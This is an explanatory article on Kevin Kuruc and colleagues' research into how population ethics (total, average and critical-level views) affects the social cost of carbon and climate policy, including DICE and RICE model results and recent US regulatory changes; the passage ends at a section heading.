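# Kevin Kuruc on population ethics, climate policy and the social cost of carbon

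## The social cost of carbon and the question of how to count people

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the present and future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists have published estimates of it since the early 1990s, and governments use it to decide how much a cut in emissions is worth. Much of the harm falls on people not yet born, so every estimate depends on how many of them there will be and how much their well-being counts. Kevin Kuruc, an economist at Middlebury College in Vermont, studies this dependence and works with the philosopher Mark Budolfson, the economist Dean Spears and others on how to judge climate policy when the number of future people is not fixed.

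### From a tonne to a dollar figure

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted by a power station this year adds to the stock in the atmosphere. The oceans slowly absorb part of it, and the rest can trap heat for centuries, making each later year very slightly warmer than it would otherwise have been. The extra warmth does damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, mentions effects on farm productivity, property damage from natural disasters and the cost of heating and air conditioning. To isolate the effect of one tonne, an economist typically runs a model of the world with and without it, and puts a money value on the difference in each year.

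The last step is discounting, which converts future harm into its value today. If D(t) is the extra damage in year t and r is the discount rate, then

SCC = sum over all years t of D(t) / (1 + r)^t

Small changes in r matter a great deal over long periods. *How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which climate change will cause $100 trillion of damage in a hundred years, and spending $10 trillion today would prevent it. At 2 percent, the damage has a present value of about $14 trillion, more than the spending needed to prevent it, but at 3 percent the present value is only about $5 trillion, so the spending is not worthwhile.

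Economists often build the rate from a formula based on the work of Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and economist:

r = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, which is an empirical forecast. The other two terms are ethical. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. Inequality aversion, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a ρ of 0.1 percent and average growth of 1.3 percent, which gave a discount rate of 1.4 percent (implying an η of 1). In response, the American economist William Nordhaus used a baseline rate of 5.5 percent and arrived at a much more moderate climate policy. He attributed their difference to the discount rate, not to any disagreement about the climate.

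Some economists instead infer r from market interest rates, hoping to avoid ethical judgments. Kemp and Van Doren object that these rates reflect how living people trade their own present against their own future. The rates do not measure how much those people owe to later generations, who cannot take part in the market.

### Integrated assessment models and DICE

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links population, the economy, emissions, warming and damage. Most studies of population ethics and climate adapt Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), which treats the world as a single region. In DICE, labour, capital and productivity generate output, output generates emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output. Mintz-Woo explains in *The Ethics of Measuring Climate Change Impacts* that the damage term is quadratic in temperature,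 so each further degree does more damage than the one before. Little evidence supports the term's coefficients, because global temperature has stayed within a narrow range for millennia. Nordhaus himself called such damage functions "placeholders subject to further research".

In DICE, the modeller sets the path of future population, and nothing in the model can change it. Neither warming nor a carbon tax affects how many children people have. A higher population path means more workers, more emissions and more people harmed by warming.

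To compare policies, the model also needs a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by the well-being of the people in them. The standard version of DICE adds up everyone's well-being, discounting well-being in later years. Mintz-Woo classes this as discounted total utilitarianism, a moral position that users of the model adopt whether or not they notice.

### The number in government

The social cost of carbon is mainly used to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. If a rule on car exhausts prevents a million tonnes of emissions and the social cost of carbon is $50 a tonne, the rule has a climate benefit of $50 million, which can be compared with its cost to carmakers and drivers. US agencies began making this calculation in 2008, after a federal court ruling on fuel efficiency, and they have also used the figure in decisions on oil and gas leasing.

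The official US value for the social cost of carbon has changed with each president. Kemp and Van Doren give $42 a tonne under Barack Obama, $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. The first Trump administration counted only harm inside the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Biden's officials counted harm worldwide. They first published a value of $51 using a 3 percent rate, then adopted a new model and a 2 percent rate. The lower rate accounted for most of the increase to $190.

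The US government has had no official social cost of carbon since January 2025. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed *Unleashing American Energy* (White House, 2025), an executive order that disbanded the interagency group responsible for the estimates and withdrew its work. It also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider removing the calculation from every federal permitting and regulatory decision. On 5 May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies that the cases in which they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases would be "few to none".

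The change was evident in February 2026, when EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the emission standards for motor vehicles. EPA (2026) based the decision on a lack of legal authority and made no new finding on climate science. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares EPA's economic analyses of the standards and of their repeal. In 2024, EPA priced the avoided emissions using the social cost of greenhouse gases and found net benefits through 2055 of about $2 trillion from the standards for lighter vehicles and $280 billion from those for heavy vehicles. In 2026, it estimated that repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions over the same period but did not assign them a monetary value. It modelled repeal under four scenarios. In the least favourable, repeal cost society $180 billion more than it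 saved, and in the most favourable it saved $920 billion more than it cost.

The two sets of figures also differ because the 2026 analysis left out the health effects of other pollutants and used different assumptions about tax credits and electric cars. Still, the missing carbon price is large enough to decide the result. At $190 a tonne, 8.3 billion tonnes come to nearly $1.6 trillion, well above the most favourable of EPA's scenarios, though this rough figure ignores discounting between now and the year of each emission. *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, puts the climate damage that the standards would have avoided at $87 billion a year.

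EPA has since gone further, with a rule that repeals most of the 2024 carbon standards for fossil-fuel power plants. GAO, the federal audit office, reports in its review *Environmental Protection Agency* that EPA published the repeal on 17 September 2026, with an effective date of 16 November. The social cost of carbon still appears in policy outside the federal government. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reported in October that the governor of Virginia had included language about it in a new energy plan.

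Clark's memo cites eight uncertainties to justify the federal retreat. They include how to predict world population growth, which is a demographic question, and which discount rate to use, which is at least partly an ethical one. The memo does not distinguish between the two kinds of question, and its list does not mention how to value lives that a policy adds or prevents.

### Total, average and critical level

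In *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) introduce that problem with a simple case. A decision affects nobody now alive but creates one new person, whose life is good but below the average. Suppose four people each have a lifetime well-being of 10, on a scale where 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and the new person would have 6.

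On the total view, an outcome with a larger sum of well-being is better. The sum rises from 40 to 46, so the addition is an improvement. On the timeless average view, an outcome is better if the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, including past people, is higher. The average falls from 10 to 9.2, so the addition makes things worse. Someone who considers only the people who exist either way finds no change.

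A third family of rules sets a critical level, the lifetime well-being above which adding a person makes an outcome better. These rules subtract the critical level from each person's well-being and add up the results. The total view is the special case in which the critical level is zero.

| Rule | Without the new person | With the new person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 40 | 46 | Better |
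| Timeless average view | 10 | 9.2 | Worse |
| Critical level of 4 | 24 | 26 | Better |
| Critical level of 8 | 8 | 6 | Worse |
| Only those who exist either way | 40 | 40 | No change |

Each rule has a well-known problem. The total view implies the "repugnant conclusion" that for any population, however happy, some vast population with lives barely worth living is better. On the average view, one excellent generation followed by nothing is better than a long history of generations only slightly less excellent. The average view also makes the value of a birth today depend on how well people lived in the Stone Age, since their lives count toward the average. A positive critical level makes the repugnant conclusion less extreme, but it counts some lives that are good for the people who live them as making the world worse.

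The last row of the table probably comes closest to most people's first thought, that an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This view is hard to defend, for a reason Kuruc and colleagues take from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose that adding a person at a wellbeing level of 5 and adding the same person at 7 are both exactly neutral. Each resulting world is then as good as the world without that person, so the two are equally good. But they contain the same people, and one person is better off in the second while nobody is worse off, so the second must be better. To keep neutrality, one would have to give up either the consistency of the ranking or the principle that the world is better when someone gains and nobody loses.

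Another way to avoid the question is to say that worlds with different numbers of people cannot be compared. The authors reply that nearly every policy changes, at least indirectly, how many people ever live, so on this view almost no policy could be judged. Nor could anyone say that humanity's present course is better than extinction tomorrow. The calculation therefore has to include some existence value, meaning the value a welfare function gives to a life being lived at all. This value may be positive or negative, depending on how good the life is.

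### Harm to people and changes in their number

How to weigh harm to a given number of future people is a different question from how to value a change in that number, though the two are easy to confuse.

Discounting, inequality aversion and the size of the population forecast all belong to the first. If demographers revise their projections upward, the same warming hurts more people, which tends to raise the social cost of carbon. One can accept that without a view on whether a larger population is good. On discounting, Kuruc and colleagues hold that a fair ranking must not depend on who has the good lives and who has the bad ones. This rules out counting people for less because of when they were born, except to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. DICE uses the total view but breaks this principle by having a positive rate of time preference, so the choice of a discount rate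 does not settle the choice of a population rule.

The second question arises only with a variable population, that is, when the options differ in how many people ever exist. Suppose instead that N people will ever live, whatever anyone does about emissions. The timeless average is then the total divided by N, and dividing every outcome by the same number cannot change their order. The social cost of carbon stays the same as well. It is a ratio, the welfare lost through one more tonne over the welfare gained from one more dollar today, and N cancels. A user of DICE who takes the population path as given can therefore switch between the total and the timeless average view without moving the result by a cent. (The same is not true of the per-period average view, which some climate models use and which averages within each period before adding up the periods.)

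When policy or events change the number of births, N no longer cancels. Climate change might reduce births by killing people before they have children or by lowering the number of people the earth can support, and policies aimed at fertility change births directly. The two views can then disagree, as they do over the newcomer with a well-being of 6. How often they disagree about real policies is partly an empirical question that economists can help answer.

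### Kuruc's part in the research

Kuruc earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2019 and taught at the University of Oklahoma until 2023. In 2022 he joined the Population Wellbeing Initiative, a research group at UT Austin, where he remains a research fellow. According to Middlebury College's *Kevin Kuruc*, he became an assistant professor there in 2025 and works on macroeconomics, chiefly growth and development, and on agricultural and environmental economics. He also studies the welfare of farm animals.

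Kuruc's curriculum vitae (Kuruc 2024) lists his publications on population and climate, nearly all of them co-authored. In 2021 he published a study of fair national emission targets with Budolfson, Spears and four others, and joined more than twenty scholars in a letter arguing that an acceptable theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion. In the 2022 survey, he, Budolfson and Spears argued that rival views mostly agree on policy. The same year, he and a larger team concluded in *Demography* that high-fertility families passing on their habits would not be enough to keep the population growing in the long run. By January 2024 two more papers were under review. One, with Maya Eden, is on population size and income per person. *Is Less Really More?*, with Sangita Vyas, Budolfson, Michael Geruso and Spears, compares a shrinking population's effects on the climate with its effects on productivity.

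Kuruc builds partly on other people's research. Climate-model studies of population ethics from 2017 and 2019 supplied the first numbers, and Budolfson and Spears made the case for agreement between rival views in 2021.

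## 2017 to 2021: total and average views in climate models

*Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) compared the carbon prices that the DICE model produces under several forecasts of world population and under the total and average views. Eight researchers wrote the paper, including Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears but not Kuruc. They used Nordhaus's 2013 version of the model and kept his rate of time preference (1.5 percent) and inequality aversion (1.45). Their only other change was to fix the savings rate at 25.8 percent of output, which barely affects the results.

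The population forecasts came from the United Nations' 2015 projections. Women have on average half a child more in the UN's high projection than in the medium one, and half a child fewer in the low one. The population reaches 9.7 billion by 2050 in the medium projection and 8.7 billion in the low one. The UN's figures stop at 2100, so the authors let growth taper to zero over the following century. They also added an "Ultralow" projection, in which fertility settles at 1.5 children per woman and the population keeps changing after 2100.

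For each path the model searches for the carbon price that maximises social welfare. At that optimum the price equals the social cost of carbon. The two welfare functions are

Total view: W = sum over all years t of b(t) × N(t) × u(t)

Per-period average view: W = sum over all years t of b(t) × u(t)

where N(t) is the population in year t, u(t) is average well-being in that year, and b(t) is the discount factor, which shrinks as t grows. The first is the standard DICE function. The second drops the population, so a year with twelve billion people in it carries no more weight than a year with six billion.

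### Larger populations, higher carbon prices

Moving from the low to the high population projection raises the social cost of carbon in 2025 by 85 percent on the total view and by 5 percent on the per-period average view. The gap widens with time on the total view, to 120 percent in 2050, and the low projection delays full decarbonisation by more than half a century. With the Ultralow population, full decarbonisation is never optimal on the total view.

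These effects are large for climate economics. Scovronick and colleagues calculate that, on the total view, switching between the high and low population projections changes policy about as much as moving the rate of time preference between 0.1 and 1.5 percent. That range covers most of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, which is about ethics, whereas the projections differ in how many children people will have. The total and average views both recommend much more mitigation than business as usual, which Kuruc and colleagues later read as agreement on the direction of policy.

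With a larger population, temperatures also peak earlier and lower under the optimal policy. More people produce more emissions, but the higher carbon price brings forward full decarbonisation. This happens under both views, and more strongly under the total view. Gaffin and O'Neill had found the opposite in 1997 with an early version of DICE. Scovronick and colleagues attribute the contradiction to an error in that version, which Nordhaus later acknowledged. The error made clean technology more expensive over time, so the modelled world never fully decarbonised.

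### Why the two rules give different prices

A short derivation from the two welfare functions above explains most of the gap between 85 and 5 percent. Its steps and round numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Suppose a tonne emitted today causes D(t) dollars of damage in year t, shared equally by the N(t) people alive that year. Each loses D(t)/N(t) dollars. Let R(t) be the value of an extra dollar to an average person in year t, relative to its value to an average person today. If people grow richer, R(t) is below 1.

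On the total view, N(t) people each bear a loss of D(t)/N(t), so N(t) cancels and the loss depends on the whole sum D(t). The same cancellation applies to a dollar given up today. The result is

SCC (total view) = sum of b(t) × R(t) × D(t)

On the per-period average view, only the fall in that year's average matters, and this is proportional to D(t)/N(t). A dollar given up today lowers today's average in proportion to 1/N(0). Dividing one by the other gives

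SCC (per-period average view) = sum of b(t) × R(t) × D(t) × N(0)/N(t)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. If the population grows from 8 billion to 10 billion, the factor is 0.8, and a dollar of damage in the later year counts as 80 cents. If it shrinks from 8 billion to 5.5 billion, the factor is about 1.45, and a dollar of damage counts as about $1.45. For given damages, averaging within periods therefore lowers the social cost of carbon when the population is growing and raises it when the population is shrinking.

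Damages, however, grow with the number of people exposed, so D(t) can be written as N(t) × d(t), where d(t) is the loss per person. The total view then gives the sum of b × R × N(t) × d(t). The per-period average view gives N(0) times the sum of b × R × d(t), which does not include future population. If warming costs everyone one dollar in a given year, the harm under the total view, before discounting and the adjustment for income, is $10 billion with 10 billion people and $5.5 billion with 5.5 billion. Under the per-period average view it is $8 billion either way, because the loss per person is multiplied by the number of people alive today.

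The cancellation is not quite complete in DICE. A larger population produces and emits more, and the extra warming raises d(t) for everybody. It also leaves the average person slightly poorer, because output grows proportionally less than the workforce. These two effects account for the remaining 5 percent in 2025, and they grow as the population paths diverge.

Scovronick and colleagues separated the two channels with two artificial runs. In one, they used the high population in the economy, where it drives output and emissions, and the low population in the welfare function. In the other, they did the reverse. For the first several decades, the optimal carbon price followed whichever population was in the welfare function. The two price paths crossed only late in this century, as the extra emissions began to matter more than the extra weight on the future.

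### What the per-period rule leaves out

The 2017 result does not imply that people who care about average well-being should care little about how many people warming will hurt, because the timeless average view behaves quite differently.

When emissions do not change how many people ever live, the timeless average view gives the same social cost of carbon as the total view, because it only divides every outcome by a constant. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues, 2018) adds that the two views also respond alike when the projected population changes. The constant is larger for the high projection than for the low one, but it cancels within each projection. The 2025 carbon price would therefore rise by the same 85 percent under the timeless average view as under the total view, if both discounted well-being in the same way or not at all.

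Critical levels also don't affect which policy is best when the population is the same under every policy, because subtracting a constant from each person's well-being lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. The difference between 85 and 5 percent therefore comes from a decision not to weight a harm by the number of people who suffer it, which is a narrower issue than the old debate about the quantity and quality of lives.

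Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears criticised this decision in their 2022 survey, although two of the three had helped to write the 2017 paper. They objected that averaging within generations violates impartiality between people born in large and small generations. Suppose one generation has ten members and another has two. Someone in the large generation has a well-being of 10, and someone in the small generation has 0. If they exchange places, the large generation's average falls by 1 and the small generation's rises by 5, so the sum of the averages rises by 4, even though the world contains the same lives and only their dates have changed. Kuruc and colleagues point out that the problem remains even without discounting.

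Scovronick and colleagues chose this practice because it fits the period-by-period structure of DICE and contrasts clearly with the total view, and they cite a similar rule in earlier work on national accounting. They also note that "average utilitarianism" is ambiguous when people live at different times, and that discounting makes it more ambiguous. Fleurbaey and colleagues observe that if the modeller discounts well-being but not the number of people it is divided by, social welfare rises merely because people live at earlier dates. Discounting both removes that problem, but in a model with a given population it produces the same carbon price as the total view.

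The strongest defence of the per-period rule is that it does not require anyone to know how well people lived in the Stone Age. But the total view shares that advantage, as the 2017 authors acknowledge, and it does not discriminate between generations by size. The per-period rule seems useful mainly as a diagnostic, for switching off the population weight to see how much it affects the results.

Within-period averaging may also have entered the literature by oversight. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Climate Policy and the Future of World Economic Development*, remark that the economist Robert Pindyck left population out of his 2013 welfare function, so he appeared to adopt this averaging without saying so.

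### Whether a smaller population is better

So far the modeller has taken the population as given and looked for the best climate policy. Scovronick and colleagues also compared the population paths themselves, each under its own optimal policy. Existence value now matters because the population differs between the options. The table gives each path's value as a percentage of that of the UN's medium path.

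| Welfare function | Low path | Medium path | High path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-period average view | 100.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Total view, DICE's default critical level ($3,775 a year) | 40.4 | 100 | 192.3 |
| Total view, critical level of about $730 a year | 71.1 | 100 | 144.0 |

On the per-period average view, slower population growth is a very slight improvement, because people are a little better off on average and the average excludes people who are never born. On the total view, it is a large loss, because the well-being those people would have had far exceeds the gain to the people who do live.

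The sizes of the total view's percentages are less reliable than their direction. They depend on the critical level, the income at which an extra life is assumed to add nothing to the total, which is $3,775 a year in DICE. Scovronick and colleagues also tried a critical level of $10,000, which they consider too high because it would count a life on the average income of Morocco or Ukraine as making the world worse. Even then, the larger population had the higher total value, because the extra people lowered the total for several decades but their richer descendants raised it by more. The high and low population paths reached equal value only at a critical level of $43,915, roughly the income per head of the United Kingdom at the time. This robustness depends on the ethical rule and on the economic forecast in DICE, in which average income nearly doubles between 2020 and 2050 and rises further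 after that.

The finding is hard to reconcile with a common proposal in the climate literature to limit warming by slowing population growth through education and family planning. All the leading cost-benefit climate models used the total view, and given the climate effects in DICE, the smaller population is worse under that view. A modeller needs something like the average view to endorse the proposal on climate grounds alone.

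Slower population growth also saves the most money in the near term on the total view. If warming must stay below 2°C, moving from the medium to the low population path cuts the cost of mitigation by about $30 billion in 2020 and $157 billion in 2050. For comparison, the paper cites annual funding gaps of about $5 billion for modern contraception and $40 billion for good schooling in poorer countries. On the per-period average view there is almost no saving for decades, although the population and its emissions are the same in both cases. The total view gives early savings because there will be fewer people to protect, which lowers the carbon price now, but a planner who holds that view would not welcome the smaller population.

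The low path assumes half a child fewer per woman everywhere, including rich countries where better schools and contraception would change little. The model also omits the benefits of such programmes for women's health, equality and education, which could justify the programmes regardless of their effect on the climate. Slower population growth could still be an improvement on the total view if these benefits raised average well-being enough.

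The population path in these runs also ignores any effect of warming on births and deaths. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain how such an effect would change the social cost of carbon. If an extra tonne of emissions raises the chance of a disaster that shrinks the population, the social cost under the total view includes the value of the lost lives. Under an average view, the loss of those lives adds nothing unless the disaster also changes average well-being. For a risk of extinction, the value of the lost lives could exceed the rest of the social cost.

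### Where the future people live

DICE treats the world as one region, but most of the uncertainty about future population concerns poor countries. In the 2019 study, seven of the 2017 paper's eight authors used RICE, Nordhaus's twelve-region version of the model. Kuruc was again not an author. Budolfson and colleagues used the total view throughout, with a time preference of 1.5 percent and an inequality aversion of 1.5.

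They first show why population growth works like a discount rate. If the population grows at a constant rate g, N(t) equals today's population multiplied by e^(g×t). Discounting at the rate ρ multiplies the value of year t by e^(−ρ×t). The weight on average well-being in year t is therefore proportional to e^((g − ρ)×t), so an extra percentage point of growth exactly offsets an extra percentage point of time preference. In their model runs, each additional 0.1 percentage points of constant growth raised the near-term carbon tax by about 7 percent. A shrinking population has the opposite effect because a negative g adds to the discounting. Kuruc studies this case in later papers.

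With the UN's population projections, the optimal tax in 2025 was 65 percent higher on the high path than on the low one, and by 2085 it was 2.6 times as high. The optimal temperature was about 0.75°C higher on the low path because warming would harm fewer people. None of these paths kept warming below 2°C. The 0.75°C is the difference between two optima under Nordhaus's discounting and damage assumptions, not a forecast of how a smaller population would affect the climate.

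Replacing the older population forecast in Nordhaus's 2011 version of RICE with the UN's 2015 medium projection raised the 2025 carbon tax by 25 percent. Cutting the discount rate by half a percentage point has about the same effect, but the routine population update required no change in ethical assumptions.

Sub-Saharan Africa contributes most to the spread between the projections, and climate damage there is also high in RICE. In the 2017 paper's regional runs, switching from the medium to the low path everywhere cut the 2025 carbon price from $30.37 to $23.53 a tonne. Switching only developing regions cut it to $23.97, and switching only sub-Saharan Africa cut it by about 11 percent.

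The carbon tax also depends on how fast poor regions catch up in productivity. RICE assumes that a tenth of the remaining gap closes every decade. Budolfson and colleagues doubt this because, in their data, productivity in Africa had fallen relative to the United States. Slower catch-up raises the near-term tax, because the people hurt by warming will be poorer and each dollar will matter more to them. In the longer run it lowers the tax, because the world can afford less. Slow catch-up and a large future population together would call for a much higher carbon tax today.

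### Inequality between regions and Kuruc's first climate paper

Fleurbaey and colleagues think the long debate over discounting has drawn attention away from population and two other issues, one of which is risk. If future incomes are uncertain, we have a reason to protect people who may turn out to be poor, which raises the social cost of carbon. It rises further if climate damage is worst in the futures where people are poorest. Nordhaus instead expects damage to be worst in richer futures, because a richer world emits more and has more to lose.

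The other issue is inequality among people alive at the same time. Many regional models use "Negishi weights", which count well-being in rich regions more heavily so that the existing distribution of income appears optimal. A dollar lost in a poor region then matters no more than a dollar lost in a rich one. Economists who defend these weights want to keep climate policy separate from redistribution. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that the two cannot be separated in an unequal world, and that without transfers from rich to poor, a single global carbon price can be worse than a set of prices that favours poorer people.

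Kuruc's first climate paper, the study of fair national emission targets, quantifies this argument. It appeared online in *Nature Climate Change* in September 2021. The Rutgers press release *A Utilitarian Approach to Global Climate Policy Improves Equity, Environment and Wellbeing* describes it as a benchmark that leaves poorer regions room to continue developing. Kuruc was one of three authors who led the computer modelling.

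The team removed the Negishi weights from RICE and counted everyone's well-being equally. With an inequality aversion of 1.5, a dollar lost by one person matters 2.8 times as much as a dollar lost by someone twice as rich. They computed two optimal policies, one with the same carbon price everywhere and one that let prices differ by region. Regional prices shifted the burden heavily towards rich countries.

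| Share of all future emissions | Single global price | Regional prices |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| European Union | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| China | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| India | 9.4% | 19.2% |
| Africa | 7.5% | 22.8% |

Warming peaked at 1.99°C with regional prices and 2.24°C with a single price. A single price makes deep cuts costly for the poor, so the best single-price policy cuts emissions less. The team chose a time preference of 0.8 percent to produce the 2°C peak, so that peak is not a finding. With Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, warming peaked at 2.38°C with regional prices and 2.73°C with a single price.

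The zero for the United States means that the country would decarbonise at once. The authors present the figures as a standard for judging national pledges, and suggest that rich countries could exceed their shares by buying permits from poorer ones. When they added a penalty for very rapid change, the American date for decarbonising moved to 2045 and peak warming with regional prices rose to 2.19°C. The calculation does not directly account for past emissions, which many people regard as central to fairness, and it assumes that rich countries will not make large transfers to poor ones.

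The 2021 study weighs people across regions, but its comparison of policies does not depend on the value of extra lives. Its welfare function is formally the total view, since it adds up everyone's well-being, but both policies have the same population, which the team took from the UN's 2017 medium projection. Someone who preferred the timeless average view or a positive critical level would therefore rank the two policies in the same order.

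## 2022: the argument that rival views mostly agree on climate policy

In their 2022 review, Kuruc and colleagues claim that the total and timeless average views mostly imply the same policies, even when a policy changes how many people ever live. They first use a few widely accepted axioms to narrow down the social welfare functions worth considering. They then argue that, given the facts about the world, the remaining functions rarely differ on which way policy should move.

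### When the options contain different people

Economists often try to avoid weighing one person's well-being against another's by calling a change an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. When the population can vary, some people exist in only one outcome, and it is unclear whether they gain by existing. In 2007 the economists Golosov, Jones and Tertilt set out two ways of handling this. One is to compare only the people who exist in both outcomes. Kuruc and colleagues give a case in which this method produces a circular ranking (the names in the case are added here).

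| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | never born |
| Y | 9 | never born | 9 |
| Z | never born | 11 | 0 |

Only Ann exists in both X and Y, and she is better off in X. Only Carl exists in both Y and Z, and he is better off in Y. Only Ben exists in both Z and X, and he is better off in Z. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

The other way is to assign a well-being level, such as zero, to never existing. A population of people with good lives could then never be too large, because any smaller population would deprive somebody of a good life. Both methods also face the problem that policies affect who is born. Even a change in taxes alters when couples conceive, and therefore which children they have, so two policies would eventually lead to worlds with almost nobody in common. Comparing those worlds requires a social welfare function that ignores who the people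 are.

### Four axioms and the repugnant conclusion

Kuruc and colleagues start from four axioms that economists already use when the population is fixed:

1. Social order: the ranking covers every pair of outcomes and is consistent, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which life.
3. Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, a small enough change in anyone's well-being leaves it better.
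4. Same-number Pareto: if two outcomes have the same number of people, and some are better off in the first while none are worse off, the first is better.

None of these is about the value of creating a person, but Broome's argument against neutrality relies only on the first and fourth. Together, those two imply that adding a person is neutral at no more than one level of well-being.

A fifth axiom, mere addition, requires only that an extra person with a good life, who affects nobody else, does not make the world worse. Combined with the other axioms, it implies that she makes the world better. Suppose her well-being would be 5. Adding her at 3 would not make the world worse, and 5 is better than 3, so adding her at 5 makes the world better. The same reasoning works for any positive level. Kuruc and colleagues conclude that if the ranking also never favours inequality for its own sake,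 only the total view and close relatives (such as versions that give extra weight to the worse off) satisfy all the axioms.

These axioms imply the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a world has ten people, each with a well-being of 100. By mere addition, adding 990 people at 1 makes the world no worse. Sharing the well-being equally then gives everyone 1.99, which is again no worse, and raising everyone to 2 is better. A thousand people at 2 are therefore better than ten at 100. With larger numbers, the same steps show that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten people at 100.

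Many theorists have tried to escape by giving up mere addition. One weaker replacement requires only that people whose lives are the same under every option not affect the ranking. This allows a positive critical level but rules out the timeless average view, because that view's rankings depend on the lives of the long dead.

Kuruc and colleagues do not treat avoiding the repugnant conclusion as a test that a theory must pass. They rely on a 2021 result by Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, that every plausible theory has some such implication. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) explain that the usual examples leave out people who exist whatever we choose. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, all with miserable lives at a wellbeing of −10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding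 100,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.9, so the timeless average view favours adding the 100,000 barely good lives. Unlike the total view, it even favours adding 100,000 people at exactly zero over adding the ten at 100.

Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher who proved several of the impossibility theorems in this field, instead concludes from such cases that the broader test is too strict because it eliminates too many theories at once, according to a footnote in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021). The original version could then still count as an objection to the total view. The joint statement that Kuruc signed in 2021 leaves this open, since its signatories deny that a theory must avoid the conclusion but do not ask anyone to accept it as true.

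### A model of a shrinking population

Kuruc and colleagues illustrate agreement with a question on which one would expect the total and average views to clash: whether it would be good to slow a decline in population. In their model, average well-being grows at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate n, with n above g. Both start at 1, and a well-being of 0 is neutral. After t years the population is e^(−n×t) and average well-being is e^(g×t). Adding up over all future time gives

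Number of life-years = 1/n

Total well-being = 1/(n − g)

Average well-being = n/(n − g)

The table shows what happens when the annual decline slows from 2 to 1.5 percent, using illustrative rates.

| Growth in well-being (g) | Total, n = 2% | Total, n = 1.5% | Average, n = 2% | Average, n = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 2 | 3 |
| 0% | 50 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| −1% | 33 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

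When well-being is growing, slower population decline is better on both the total and average views. It puts a larger share of all lives into later, happier years, which raises the average. If well-being is constant, the average does not change. If well-being is falling, slower population decline lowers the average but still raises the total, because every life in the model remains worth living.

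The agreement in the first row therefore depends on an economic forecast and on the assumption that population size does not affect g. If a larger population made each person poorer, as Malthus thought, the two views could disagree even in a growing economy. Kuruc and colleagues think modern growth theory supports the opposite view, that larger populations raise productivity.

To add a critical level to the model, one subtracts that level, multiplied by the number of life-years, from the total. If well-being grows by 1 percent a year, the slower decline is then better at any critical level below six times today's average well-being. If well-being falls by 1 percent a year, the critical level must be below 0.4 times today's average for the slower decline to be better. The choice of critical level therefore hardly matters unless one expects well-being to fall, in which case it determines which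 path is better.

### Counting the people who came before

The model starts today, but the timeless average includes everyone who has ever lived. Budolfson and Spears argue that future people will be better off than past people were, so adding more of them raises this average, even if each is slightly worse off as a result. Including past people can therefore remove the disagreement in the table's last row, where slower decline adds life-years with an average well-being of 0.4. If the timeless average would otherwise be below 0.4, slower decline raises it.

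It is no coincidence that 0.4 is also the limit for the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view when enough people are unaffected by the choice. Suppose Z people exist whatever we do, with an average well-being of c, and we add m people with an average of x. The overall average changes by

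m × (x − c) / (Z + m)

If Z is much larger than m, this is very close to m × (x − c) / Z. Since Z is the same for every option, the average view ranks options by m × (x − c), as a view with a critical level of c does.

The effect can be large. In an example adapted from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have a well-being of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create a trillion people at 1.5. If we ignore past people, the first option has the higher average, 2 against about 1.5. But if we also count 100 billion past people with an average of 0, the averages are 0.18 and 1.36, so the second option ranks higher. By the formula in their theorem, about 3.4 billion past people with that average would be enough to reverse the ranking.

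About 100 billion humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas also count animals, and estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Most had short lives, so their average well-being was probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If so, the average and total views nearly agree on many decisions.

An averagist could reply that a mouse should count for less than a person. Weighting by brain cells and lifespan reduces the estimate to about 10^13, still a thousand times the number of humans alive today. An averagist could also leave out everyone we cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that people living at different times would then apply the same theory to different populations, and could work against each other even if they agreed on all the facts. The averagist can accept that problem, or accept the number of individuals as a reason for action,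 which the average view seemed to avoid.

### One formula for many views

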